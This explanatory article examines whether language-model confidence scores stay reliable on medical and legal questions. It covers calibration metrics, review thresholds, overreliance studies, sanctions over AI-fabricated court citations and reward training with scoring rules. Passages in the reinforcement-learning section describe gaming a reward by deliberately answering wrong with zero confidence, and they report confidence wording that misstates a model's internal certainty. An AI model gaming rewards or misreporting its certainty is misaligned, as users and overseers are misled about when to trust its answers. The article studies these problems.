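# Does a language model's confidence stay reliable in medicine and law? How to test it and what tests have found

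## What a confidence score is and what it means for it to carry over

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 attached to an answer and read as the probability that the answer is right. When a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gives a wrong answer, it is usually written as fluently as a right one. The score is meant to help a reader tell them apart. For example, a pharmacist might accept a drug dose that the model scored at 0.97 but would look up one scored at 0.55.

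Researchers have mostly developed these scores on general knowledge, school mathematics and trivia, where questions are plentiful and answers are easy to check. A score that is accurate on trivia may be very inaccurate on the questions that come up in hospitals and law firms, such as one about a rash or a lease, and the only way to know is to measure it on those questions.

### Where the number comes from

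Sotorasib is a cancer drug that targets KRAS G12C, a mutant form of a protein. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked "What is the target of sotorasib?" and answers G12C on some runs and G12D on others, with identical instructions. There are five common ways to score a model's confidence in such an answer.

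- Stated confidence: the prompt asks for a number, and the model writes one out as part of its reply ("KRAS G12C, 0.9").
- Token probability: the model computes a probability for each token it writes, and multiplying these gives a probability for the whole answer.
- Self-consistency: someone puts the question to the model ten times, say, and takes the share of replies that agree with the most common one. Seven times G12C and three times G12D makes 0.7.
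- Semantic entropy: software groups the repeated answers by meaning, so that two phrasings of G12C count as one, and calculates how widely the answers spread over the groups.
- A probe: a small classifier reads the model's activations (the numbers inside the network while it works on the question) and predicts from them whether the answer is right.

A probe needs access to the model's internals. Using token probabilities requires a provider that releases them, which not all do. The two sampling methods work with any chatbot but multiply the computation needed.

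Confidence scores also differ in what they measure, and only some of them estimate the chance that an answer is right. Token probability is the probability of a particular wording. In an example from *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020), the right answer to a question about somebody's character has a probability of 0.04 when the word is "devoted" and 0.94 when it is "dedicated". One way around this is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the token "True" as the score. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) calls this P(True).

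Self-consistency measures agreement of the model with itself. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten gets 1.0, and semantic entropy has the same blind spot, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. Semantic entropy also runs the wrong way for a confidence score. With shares $q_k$ of the answers in each group of meanings, a simple version is

$$H = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k$$

which is 0 when all answers agree and about 0.61 for the split of seven to three. It rises as the answers scatter, and it can exceed 1. *BaseCal* (2026) rescales it to the range from 0 to 1 before comparing it with accuracy. Anyone who reads that a method based on semantic entropy is "well calibrated" should therefore ask how its developers did the rescaling, and on which questions.

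### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 80% of its answers with a confidence score of 0.8 are right. Discrimination is the degree to which right answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones. Psychologists draw the same distinction when they study how well people judge their own answers, and Steyvers and Peters (2025) apply it to both people and language models in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*.

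Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 of its answers a confidence score of 0.9, and 42 of those are right. It gives the other 40 a score of 0.6, and 24 of those are right. In total, 66 answers are right and 34 are wrong.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size:

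$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. In the upper bin, accuracy is 42/60 = 0.7 and confidence is 0.9, so the gap is 0.2. In the lower bin, accuracy and confidence are both 0.6, so the gap is 0. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

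$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

At a confidence of 0.9, the squared error is 0.01 for each right answer and 0.81 for each wrong one. At 0.6, it is 0.16 and 0.36. The sum is 42 × 0.01 + 18 × 0.81 + 24 × 0.16 + 16 × 0.36 = 24.6, and dividing by 100 gives 0.246. Lower is better, so this is a poor result, barely below the 0.25 that a confidence of 0.5 on every answer would give.

For discrimination the standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a way of drawing it, and there is a simpler reading: pick one right and one wrong answer at random, and AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is perfect. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, give half credit for ties, which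 leads to

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{(\text{pairs with the right answer higher}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{tied pairs})}{n_{\text{right}} \times n_{\text{wrong}}}$$

There are 66 × 34 = 2,244 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in 42 × 16 = 672 of them, and the two are tied in 42 × 18 + 24 × 16 = 1,140. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (672 + 570)/2,244, or about 0.55.

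The formula in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) omits the half credit for ties and, taken literally, would give 0.30 here. A model that writes only a few round numbers produces many ties, so it is worth checking how a test counted them.

Suppose the model instead gives all 100 answers a confidence of 0.66. They all fall in one bin, whose confidence and accuracy are both 0.66, so the ECE is 0. Every pair of answers is tied, so the AUROC is 0.5. The score is perfectly calibrated by the most common measure, but it doesn't help a reader find the 34 wrong answers. The table compares these scores with the original ones and with a third version, in which the 0.9 answers are relabelled 0.7 because only 70% of them are right.

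| Confidence on the same 100 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on 60 answers, 0.6 on 40 | 0.12 | 0.246 | 0.55 |
| 0.66 on all answers | 0 | 0.224 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 on 60 answers, 0.6 on 40 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.55 |

The useless constant beats the original scores on two measures out of three, including the Brier score, which people often recommend because it reflects both properties. The Brier score is the sum of two parts, and lower is better. One part measures miscalibration and is 0.024 for the original scores. The other depends on how well the scores sort the answers into groups of different accuracy. The original scores do slightly better than the constant on this second part (0.222 against 0.224), but that 0.002 advantage is smaller than the 0.024 added by their overconfidence. Relabelling removes the miscalibration part and leaves AUROC unchanged. *What LLM Forecasters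 Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) explains that AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so no rescaling that keeps the order can change it.

A high AUROC is therefore not evidence of calibration. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) imagine someone who gives 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. The scores discriminate perfectly, but anyone who took the 99% at face value would trust answers that are always wrong. They explain that poor calibration leads users to misread the score, while a score with no discrimination gives them no information about which answers are more likely to be right.

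### What changes between one domain and another

The source domain is the kind of question used to train or fit the confidence method. The target domain is the kind of question for which people will use the confidence, here medical or legal. An out-of-domain test uses a kind of question that played no part in the training or fitting. For example, in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) train on academic multiple-choice questions, school mathematics and trivia, and keep medical and legal questions back for the test.

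Confidence "carries over" to another domain if answers scored 0.8 are still correct 80% of the time and higher-scored answers are still more likely to be correct than lower-scored ones. One condition can hold without the other, because "another domain" covers at least four separate changes.

A change in subject matter is the obvious reason a confidence score might not carry over. A probe fitted on trivia has been fitted only to the activations that trivia questions produce. The pattern that separated right from wrong answers there, perhaps just the difference between famous and obscure names, may not separate them in tax law. If it doesn't, the probe's scores lose their discrimination.

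Base accuracy, the share of all questions in a set that the model answers correctly, can change even when the subject stays the same, because some questions are harder. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) separates this shift in difficulty from the shift in content. A method that returns the same confidence on harder questions becomes overconfident by the drop in accuracy. For example, a constant confidence of 0.66 has an ECE of 0 when the model answers 66% of questions correctly, but 0.16 when it answers half correctly. The Brier score also depends on base accuracy. A constant set to the base accuracy scores about 0.22 when 66% of answers are right and 0.09 when 90% are, so a better Brier score in the easier domain may not reflect a better confidence method.

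Answer format affects both accuracy and confidence scores. A blind guess among four printed options is right a quarter of the time, but a blind guess in free text is almost never right. Free text also splits token probability among paraphrases of the same answer. Questions with several right answers lower self-consistency. For example, BioASQ, the biomedical question set that Wang and colleagues use, includes a question about approved radioprotective compounds (drugs that protect against radiation damage), for which either amifostine or palifermin counts as correct. A model that names each of them half the time is always right, but its self-consistency is 0.5.

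Exam questions nearly always have a right answer among the options, but a patient's or client's question may rest on a false premise or lack the fact that would settle it. The lack of a right answer is especially a problem for token probability on multiple-choice questions, because each option's probability is usually divided by the sum over all options. If four wrong options have raw probabilities of 0.004, 0.002, 0.001 and 0.001, the division turns the first into 0.5 and hides the low raw values that might have served as a warning. Kadavath and colleagues test for this kind of problem by replacing one option with "none of the above" and leaving the rest of the question unchanged.

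That design is useful because most comparisons change several things at once. Moving from free-text trivia to multiple-choice medicine changes the subject, difficulty and format, so if the ECE doubles, the result alone cannot show which change caused the increase.

Calibration often carries over less well than the ranking of answers, at least when the main change is in difficulty. In the earlier example, the model scored 60 answers at 0.9 and 40 at 0.6. If it gives legal answers the same scores in the same proportions, but accuracy is 20 points lower in both groups, then 30 of the 60 are right and 16 of the 40. The ECE rises from 0.12 to 0.32, while AUROC stays at about 0.55. The scores still rank the answers about as well as before but are now much too high, which refitting on local cases can correct.

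Calibration can also survive without discrimination, but this needs more special conditions. If scores vary and each one exactly matches the accuracy of the answers that receive it, higher scores go with higher accuracy, which is discrimination. For calibration to survive alone, the scores have to be close together. Suppose a method rates all legal questions as about equally unfamiliar, giving half of the answers a score of 0.72 and the other half 0.68, and 70% are right in each half. The ECE is 0.02 and the AUROC is 0.5. Rescaling can't restore discrimination here, because answers with higher scores are no more likely to be right.

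Mixing domains can similarly make a model's confidence look more reliable than it is. Suppose a test has equal numbers of medical and legal questions, and the model gets 50% of the medical ones and 70% of the legal ones right, always with a confidence of 0.6. The ECE is 0 over the whole set but 0.1 within each domain. Wang and colleagues use the same arithmetic for two versions of one model, so they compute the ECE separately for each version.

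Servajean and Servajean argue that discrimination, which AUROC measures, depends on skill at the underlying task, because a model uses the same evidence to choose an answer and to judge its confidence. A model's AUROC might therefore be lower in law than in trivia only because the model is worse at law. Psychologists account for this with meta-d′, which measures the quality of confidence ratings in the same units as skill at the task (d′). The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ shows how much of the available evidence the ratings use, with 1 as the ideal. However, meta-d′ was designed for tasks with two possible answers, and most medical and legal questions have more.

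### Why medicine and law are hard targets

Both fields use a specialised vocabulary in which very small differences matter. One letter separates the right target of sotorasib from a wrong one, and software that groups answers by meaning may well put the two together. Both fields also have many rare cases. Wang and colleagues note that models tend to learn common facts first and may never learn obscure ones, yet a rare disease or a little-used statute is where a professional would most like a second opinion. Answers also change over time, because a new guideline or judgment can make a right answer wrong without changing the model or its confidence. They vary by place too. The ordinary time limit for suing over a breach of contract is six years in England and five in Scotland, so a question that leaves out the country has no single right answer. Experts also disagree, as when two specialists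 read the same scan differently or an appeal judge dissents. Every measure above assumes a key that marks each answer right or wrong. If seven specialists in ten would accept an answer, a confidence of 0.7 might fairly describe the state of opinion, but it will be scored as underconfident against a key that records only the majority view.

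## Deciding what the confidence score will be used for

The first step in testing a confidence score is to name the decision that depends on it. The user can usually act on an answer, check it, or refer the question to someone who knows more. A score of 0.85 may be good enough for a law student choosing which cases to read next but far too low for a nurse about to give an injection.

The decision also determines which measure to look at. If a hospital sends out answers above some score without review, the score has to be well calibrated, at least around that cut-off. But if a law firm has time to check 50 answers a day and uses the score to pick which 50, only the order matters, so a score with a high AUROC will work even if every number is 0.2 too high.

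### The review threshold

The review threshold is the confidence below which an answer goes to a person for checking, and it follows from two costs. Say that a check costs 1 and always catches a wrong answer, and that a wrong answer costs $k$ if someone accepts it. Let $p$ be the probability that the answer is right. Checking costs 1 either way. Accepting costs nothing if the answer is right and $k$ if it is wrong, which is $k(1-p)$ on average. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

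$$k(1-p) < 1, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > 1 - \frac{1}{k}$$

The confidence threshold is 0.5 if an accepted error costs twice as much as a check, 0.9 if it costs ten times as much, and 0.99 if it costs 100 times as much. If an error costs no more than a check, checking isn't worthwhile. Both costs can be measured in money, minutes or anything else, as long as the unit is the same.

The formula uses the real probability that an answer is right, but the user has only the model's confidence score. Suppose $k = 10$ and the model gives 1,000 answers a score of 0.92. This is above the threshold, so the user accepts them all, expecting 80 errors at a total cost of 800, compared with 1,000 for checking every answer. If only 75% of the answers are right, the 250 errors cost 2,500, which is 1,500 more than checking every answer would have cost.

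Underconfidence costs less than overconfidence. If the model scores 1,000 answers at 0.85 and 95% of them are right, the user spends 1,000 on checks when accepting the answers would have cost 500. An unnecessary check wastes at most 1 per answer, while accepting an answer that needed a check can waste up to $k - 1$. A tester should therefore worry more about overconfidence. The ECE does not distinguish between the two, because it takes the absolute value of each gap between confidence and accuracy.

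The ECE also includes gaps between confidence and accuracy that don't affect the decision. If answers scored 0.92 are right 99% of the time, the ECE goes up, but the user would accept them either way. It is therefore worth also reporting how many answers score above the threshold and how many of those are wrong. The answers just above the threshold are worth checking separately, because a large group of easy answers at 0.99 can hide a small group at 0.91 with many errors.

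Real checks miss some errors. If a check finds only a share $d$ of the errors, the threshold becomes $1 - 1/(dk)$. With $k = 10$, a check that finds half of the errors lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8. A worse check means accepting more answers unchecked, because each check takes the same effort but finds fewer errors.

Adding referral as an option gives a second threshold. Suppose an accepted error carries a loss of 20, a quick check carries a loss of 1 and catches 70% of errors, and referral to a specialist carries a loss of 4 and catches all of them. If $p$ is the probability that an answer is correct, the expected loss is $20(1-p)$ for accepting it, $1 + 6(1-p)$ for a quick check, and 4 for referral. The policy with the lowest expected loss is to accept answers with $p$ above about 0.93, check those between 0.5 and 0.93, and refer those below 0.5.

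The threshold also depends on which reviews are penalized. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026), a study of whether models decline to answer when the right legal authority is missing, assigns a penalty of $k$ to each wrong citation and 1 to each unnecessary review, so a review that catches a real error adds no penalty. If every review of a right answer counts as unnecessary, the average penalty for checking is $p$ and the threshold becomes $k/(k+1)$. For $k = 10$ this is 0.91, almost the same as before, but for $k = 1$ it is 0.5 instead of 0.

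### How large is k?

Demir uses values of 1, 5 and 10 as illustrations and knows of no empirical estimate for legal research. Court fines for false citations give a rough idea. Suppose a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour and reading a cited case takes 15 minutes, so a check costs $75. The table uses three American penalties from 2025 and 2026.

| Penalty | k, if a check costs $75 | Review threshold |
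|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (Louisiana) | 13 | 0.925 |
| $10,000 (California) | 133 | 0.9925 |
| $109,700, including costs (Oregon) | 1,463 | 0.9993 |

These values of $k$ assume that every wrong citation leads to the penalty. If only one in ten does, the California figure drops from 133 to 13. Courts also impose one penalty for a whole brief, which may contain many errors, so the cost per error is lower still. But the table leaves out lost clients and damage to the lawyer's reputation, which may well cost more than the fine.

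No realistic test could confirm that a score is reliable at 0.9993. Even 4,400 accepted answers with no errors would only just rule out an error rate above 0.0007 at the usual 95% confidence level. A model that writes out its confidence in round numbers such as 0.9 and 0.95 cannot express a score that precise. When errors are that serious, it is sensible to check every answer and use the score, if at all, to decide which answers to check most carefully.

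A single threshold is also unlikely to suit all questions. A wrong answer about a chemotherapy dose can do much more harm than one about the dose of a throat lozenge, and a software vendor who sets one cut-off at 0.9 has in effect chosen $k = 10$ for every customer. Demir argues that the lawyer or firm using the tool should make this choice. That seems right, but the person who chooses the threshold may not be the one harmed by the errors. For example, a clinic that checks fewer answers saves staff time, but its patients bear most of the harm.

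### What people do with a confident or a hesitant answer

The threshold rule assumes that users act on the confidence score. Most chatbots don't show one, and users judge the answer by how it sounds. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people do this. They gave each of 301 adults in the United States, most without specialist knowledge, 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the probability that the model was right. Some were multiple-choice questions from academic subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM2, and others were trivia questions, answered by a version of GPT-4o.

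Participants given the models' ordinary explanations were barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' token probabilities, which participants did not see, had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same kinds of questions. Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation and had the model write that it was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". Participants were less confident in an answer when the model sounded less sure. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at spotting errors. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and a statement of certainty. When the researchers kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's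 internal confidence, to simulate a model that hedges when its confidence is low, participants' calibration and discrimination both improved.

But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not. Participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right in 33% of cases and the model was right in 39%. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but had no way of finding a better one. A confidence score therefore has limited use without a good fallback, such as a reference book or a colleague.

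The models are now old, and they got only 50% to 63% of the questions right because the researchers chose questions spread across the range of model confidence. People may do better or worse with current models that are wrong less often. The questions were also general ones, and no patient or client depended on the answers.

Evidence from medical questions is similar. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its replies began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Hedging improved people's final answers, unlike in the experiment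 by Steyvers and colleagues, but it did not eliminate overreliance.

Doctors also follow wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians received six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. That group's average diagnostic score was 73%, against 85% for the others, even though all 44 had taken a course on judging AI output. The trial was small, and it did not vary how confident the advice sounded, so it does not show whether a warning would have helped.

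Hedging affects readers, but this helps only if models hedge at the right times. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of models' step-by-step reasoning with several estimates of their internal confidence, and found that the two often don't match. DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small model, was 76% accurate on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, and 6% accurate on a set of very hard expert questions. Another language model rated how decisive DeepSeek's wording was on a scale from 0 to 1, giving it 0.67 on the legal tasks and 0.68 on the expert questions. The wording therefore gave readers little sign that the model was nearly always wrong on the expert questions.

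A test should use the same display that users will see. If the product shows a percentage, testers should check that percentage. If it turns a score into words such as "probably", testers also need to find out what probability readers take from the word, because a well-calibrated 0.7 doesn't help if most people read "probably" as 0.9.

### False citations in court

Law has an unusually good public record of people accepting wrong answers. Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists court cases in which generative AI invented content, typically citations to decisions that do not exist. Demir found 2,203 cases in it on 19 October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. In 933 of the 2,203 (about 42%), someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support.

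The total has grown quickly, but new cases may have become less frequent. In April 2026, Charlotin still described a rising rate in KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). By late October, Keckley's *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (2026) reported that the number of court cases with AI-generated errors had fallen worldwide in both the second and third quarters. Lawyers may be checking more, or courts may have stopped writing about each incident. Neither count gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings use AI without errors or how many false citations go unnoticed.

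The database includes people who are not lawyers. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that the company LawDistrict analysed 3,609 AI errors in court cases, and that 60% of the American cases involved people who represented themselves. Of the errors, 53% were invented cases, 26% were misrepresentations of real ones and 20% were false quotations. An invented case is easy to catch, since a search of a legal database will usually reveal it, but someone has to read a real case to discover that it does not support the argument.

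In *Noland v. Land* (2025), a leasing agent, Sylvia Noland, had sued a property company, Land of the Free, over pay and commissions and lost in the trial court. When she took the case to the California Court of Appeal, her lawyer's opening brief contained 23 quotations from earlier cases, and 21 of them were fabricated. Most of the cases existed but did not contain the words he attributed to them, and a few did not exist.

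The lawyer told the court that he had drafted the briefs himself, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT and checked the results for errors with other AI tools. He filed the briefs without rereading them. He said he had not known that AI could invent legal sources. The California Court of Appeal accepted that he had not meant to deceive anyone, but it ordered him to pay the court $10,000 and give his client a copy of the opinion. It also sent a copy to the State Bar, which regulates lawyers in California.

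Several checks failed in this case. The other AI tools did not remove the false quotations, and the opposing lawyers apparently noticed them only after the court raised the matter. This was one reason the judges declined to award them a share of the sanction. Most of the documented extra work fell to the court, whose staff had to look for authorities that did not exist and then research the issues without help from the brief. Noland lost her appeal because the judges considered her arguments and found them without merit, not because of the false quotations.

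Two months later, a different division of the California Court of Appeal (2025) applied the decision to another lawyer who had relied on fabricated authority. Penalties elsewhere have varied widely. A federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, possibly a record, according to KIOS. In Louisiana, a law clerk caught invented quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations, fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

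A confidence score might not have prevented any of this. The lawyers in California and Louisiana did not read their own briefs before filing them, so they might have ignored the score too. A score might help more if the software blocked the export of a document until someone had opened every low-scored citation, but that software feature would need to be tested separately.

### What court rules now require

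California and Texas have responded with rules about verification. In California, Rule 10.430 of the Rules of Court, in force since 1 September 2025, requires courts to adopt policies for their own use of generative AI, including how to deal with invented output. The rule was not a response to the Noland decision, which came eleven days after it took effect. The State Bar has since proposed amending the rule on honesty towards courts to require lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Public comment closed on 6 August 2026, and Demir lists the proposal as not yet adopted as of October.

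On 26 June 2026, the Supreme Court of Texas gave preliminary approval to changes in its rules for trial and appeal courts. Under the proposal, anyone who signs a filing would declare that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated.

The duty to check is older than these rules. In Noland, the California Court of Appeal wrote that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified". This makes the review threshold for citations in a court filing 1, regardless of what the threshold formula gives, so a lawyer can't skip reading a case because its confidence score is 0.99. Confidence scores can still help earlier in the work, for instance in deciding which of forty suggested cases to read first or which clauses in a large set of contracts to send to a senior colleague.

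### Harm in medicine and what regulators ask for

Harm from confident wrong advice is harder to count in medicine than in law. A false citation stays in a public court file with a name and date, but medical consultations are confidential. A patient who follows bad advice may also recover anyway or never connect the illness with the advice. The evidence is mostly individual case reports.

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He developed paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning and spent three weeks in hospital. His doctors had no record of the conversation, so it is unclear what advice he received or how confidently it was worded. When they put a similar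 question to ChatGPT, it suggested bromide as a substitute for chloride without a specific health warning.

In the trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, doctors made worse diagnoses after wrong advice, but the cases were on paper and no patient was at risk. Many larger fears, such as a hospital system repeating one overconfident mistake across thousands of patients, are plausible but not yet documented. This lack of documented cases matters less for setting a threshold, because a hospital can estimate $k$ for a wrong drug dose from what it already knows about medication errors, whether the dose came from a model or a person.

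Since 2016, American law has exempted some software that supports doctors' decisions from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that doctors can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains this condition in its guidance on clinical decision support software, revised in January 2026. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data it uses and how they validated it. Software for patients does not qualify for the exemption. The guidance does not require a confidence score or set a limit on calibration error. A score of 0.93 shown next to a diagnosis without explanation would do little to help a doctor review the basis for the diagnosis.

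The European Union's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to state in the instructions for use how accurate the systems are and which metrics were used. Developers will also have to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output. Medical software counts as high-risk if it needs an outside assessment under EU device law. Systems that help judges research and interpret the law also count, but a law firm's research tool generally does not. The Act does not prescribe calibration or any other metric, so a developer could comply by stating that a system is 90% accurate on average without revealing that answers with a confidence score of 0.95 are right only 80% of the time. A buyer who wants to set a confidence threshold has to ask separately for the accuracy at each confidence level.

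### Who can check an answer, and how fast

Medicine and law differ less in how much harm errors do than in how easily someone can catch them. In litigation, a lawyer can find out within minutes whether a cited case exists. Opposing counsel has a motive to look for mistakes and the judge has a duty to, though in Noland only the judges noticed them. Charlotin told AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that no lawyer knows all past cases, so checking is the only way to know that a citation is real. A filing can usually be corrected. But much legal work never reaches a court. If a model gets a contract clause wrong, nobody may notice until the parties have a dispute years later, and a client who misses a deadline because of wrong advice may lose the claim for good.

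A pharmacist can look up a standard dose about as fast as a lawyer can look up a case, but a diagnosis takes longer to check. That may require a scan, a specialist or several weeks of watching how the illness develops, and the patient may need treatment in the meantime. No opponent reads the notes looking for errors, as one would in a lawsuit, and some harm is irreversible.

Confidence scores are most useful when an answer can be checked but the check takes a lot of expert time, such as a second reading of a scan or a senior lawyer's review of a long contract, because that is where they save the most work. Checking a dose or a citation is so quick that professionals should do it every time. When nobody can check an answer before acting, the user can respond to a low score only by waiting or choosing a safer course.

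The usefulness of a confidence score also depends on whether the user can get the answer checked. A hospital doctor can ask a colleague about a doubtful answer, but a patient at home or a tenant without a lawyer may have nobody to ask. The same is true of the people who represent themselves in most of the American cases. A low score helps these users little unless it comes with contact details for someone who can check the answer.

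## Choosing how to obtain a confidence score

To obtain a confidence score, a developer can train the model with reinforcement learning, fit a probe, sample the answer repeatedly, ask the model for a word such as "probably", or switch to a model that only picks answers from a list. These methods differ in cost and in the access they require, but the most important difference for a hospital or a law firm is how each performs on questions unlike those used to develop it.

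### Reinforcement learning with a scoring rule

In reinforcement learning, the model answers a question several times, a program gives each answer a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Developers often reward only correctness, which gives the model no reason to report its confidence accurately. Some researchers therefore add a second reward based on the Brier score. If $p$ is the stated confidence and $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

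$$R = 1 - (p - c)^2$$

Suppose the true probability of a right answer is $q$. The average reward is then

$$q\,[1-(1-p)^2] + (1-q)\,[1-p^2] = 1 - q(1-q) - (p-q)^2$$

Only the last term depends on the stated confidence, and it is zero when $p = q$. The model therefore gets the highest average reward by stating the true probability. With $q = 0.7$, the average reward is 0.79 for stating 0.7, 0.75 for stating 0.9, and 0.70 for stating 1. Statisticians call a reward with this property a proper scoring rule.

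Some rewards that look just as sensible lack the property. If the reward is $1 - |p - c|$ and an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, stating 0.7 would earn 0.58 on average and stating 1 would earn 0.70, so training would push the model towards claiming certainty.

With the Brier reward alone, a model can earn the full reward of 1 by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which is more than the 0.79 for an honest attempt. Developers prevent this by also keeping the reward for correctness. With both rewards, a model that states its true probability $q$ of being right earns $1 + q^2$ on average, so being right more often always increases its reward.

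*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) combined the two rewards in a method called RLCR. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) also used reinforcement learning to train stated confidence. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) adapted the approach to models that write out their reasoning before answering. These models state their confidence before the reasoning and again after the answer.

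The two numbers have different targets. Before the reasoning, the model has only the question, so the target is the share of its attempts that are right. After the answer, the target is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If six of eight attempts are right, the early target is 0.75 for all eight, while the late target is 1 for the six right answers and 0 for the two wrong ones.

This creates a practical problem, because the training algorithm learns from differences between attempts at the same question. The reward for the early confidence varies little between attempts, so the other rewards outweigh it. Finlay and colleagues found that the model then gave only a handful of different early confidence values. They solved this by training only the early confidence for the first 100 to 400 of 500 steps.

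They trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 mathematics problems. They then tested the late confidence on other mathematics problems and on three unrelated sets: GPQA (graduate-level science), TriviaQA and SimpleQA (short but difficult factual questions). The table gives the results for the larger model, with ECE first and AUROC second.

| Training | Mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
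|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.137 / 0.61 | 0.248 / 0.63 | 0.298 / 0.60 | 0.887 / 0.58 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.162 / 0.53 | 0.400 / 0.50 | 0.418 / 0.51 | 0.942 / 0.51 |
| RLCR | 0.029 / 0.81 | 0.130 / 0.62 | 0.144 / 0.81 | 0.437 / 0.67 |
| CALIBER | 0.022 / 0.80 | 0.025 / 0.73 | 0.111 / 0.86 | 0.399 / 0.67 |

Rewarding only right answers made the confidence worse on all four sets and left it with almost no discrimination. Adding a scoring rule helped on all four, including the three unrelated to mathematics. The ECE of 0.025 on GPQA is probably a little low by chance, since the set has only 198 questions and the smaller model's ECE was 0.093.

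The SimpleQA result is worrying because the model got only about 5% of the questions right, while an ECE of 0.399 means that its average confidence could have been as high as 0.45. The AUROC of 0.67 shows that the scores still helped somewhat to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but a user who treated them as the probability of being correct would accept far too many errors. Questions about rare diseases or little-used statutes may present the same problem.

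This kind of training changes the answers as well as the scores. RLCR lowered the larger model's accuracy on GPQA from 54% to 43%, while CALIBER raised it to 58%. Anyone who adopts such a model should also retest its accuracy.

Other results from Finlay and colleagues show how misleading a test on the source domain can be. One rival method they tried trains only the confidence that the model states before reasoning. On mathematics, it gave the larger model an ECE of 0.023, almost as good as CALIBER's, but an AUROC of 0.51. Finlay and colleagues interpret this as a nearly constant score. A constant score of 0.83, the model's accuracy on mathematics, would be too high by 0.21 on GPQA, 0.21 on TriviaQA and 0.78 on SimpleQA. The method's actual ECEs were close to these, at 0.19, 0.18 and 0.76.

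They also swapped CALIBER's two targets. In the smaller model, this lowered the ECE on mathematics slightly, from 0.028 to 0.024, but raised it on the other three sets, including from 0.296 to 0.529 on SimpleQA. A developer who tested only on mathematics would have chosen the version that did worse on the other three.

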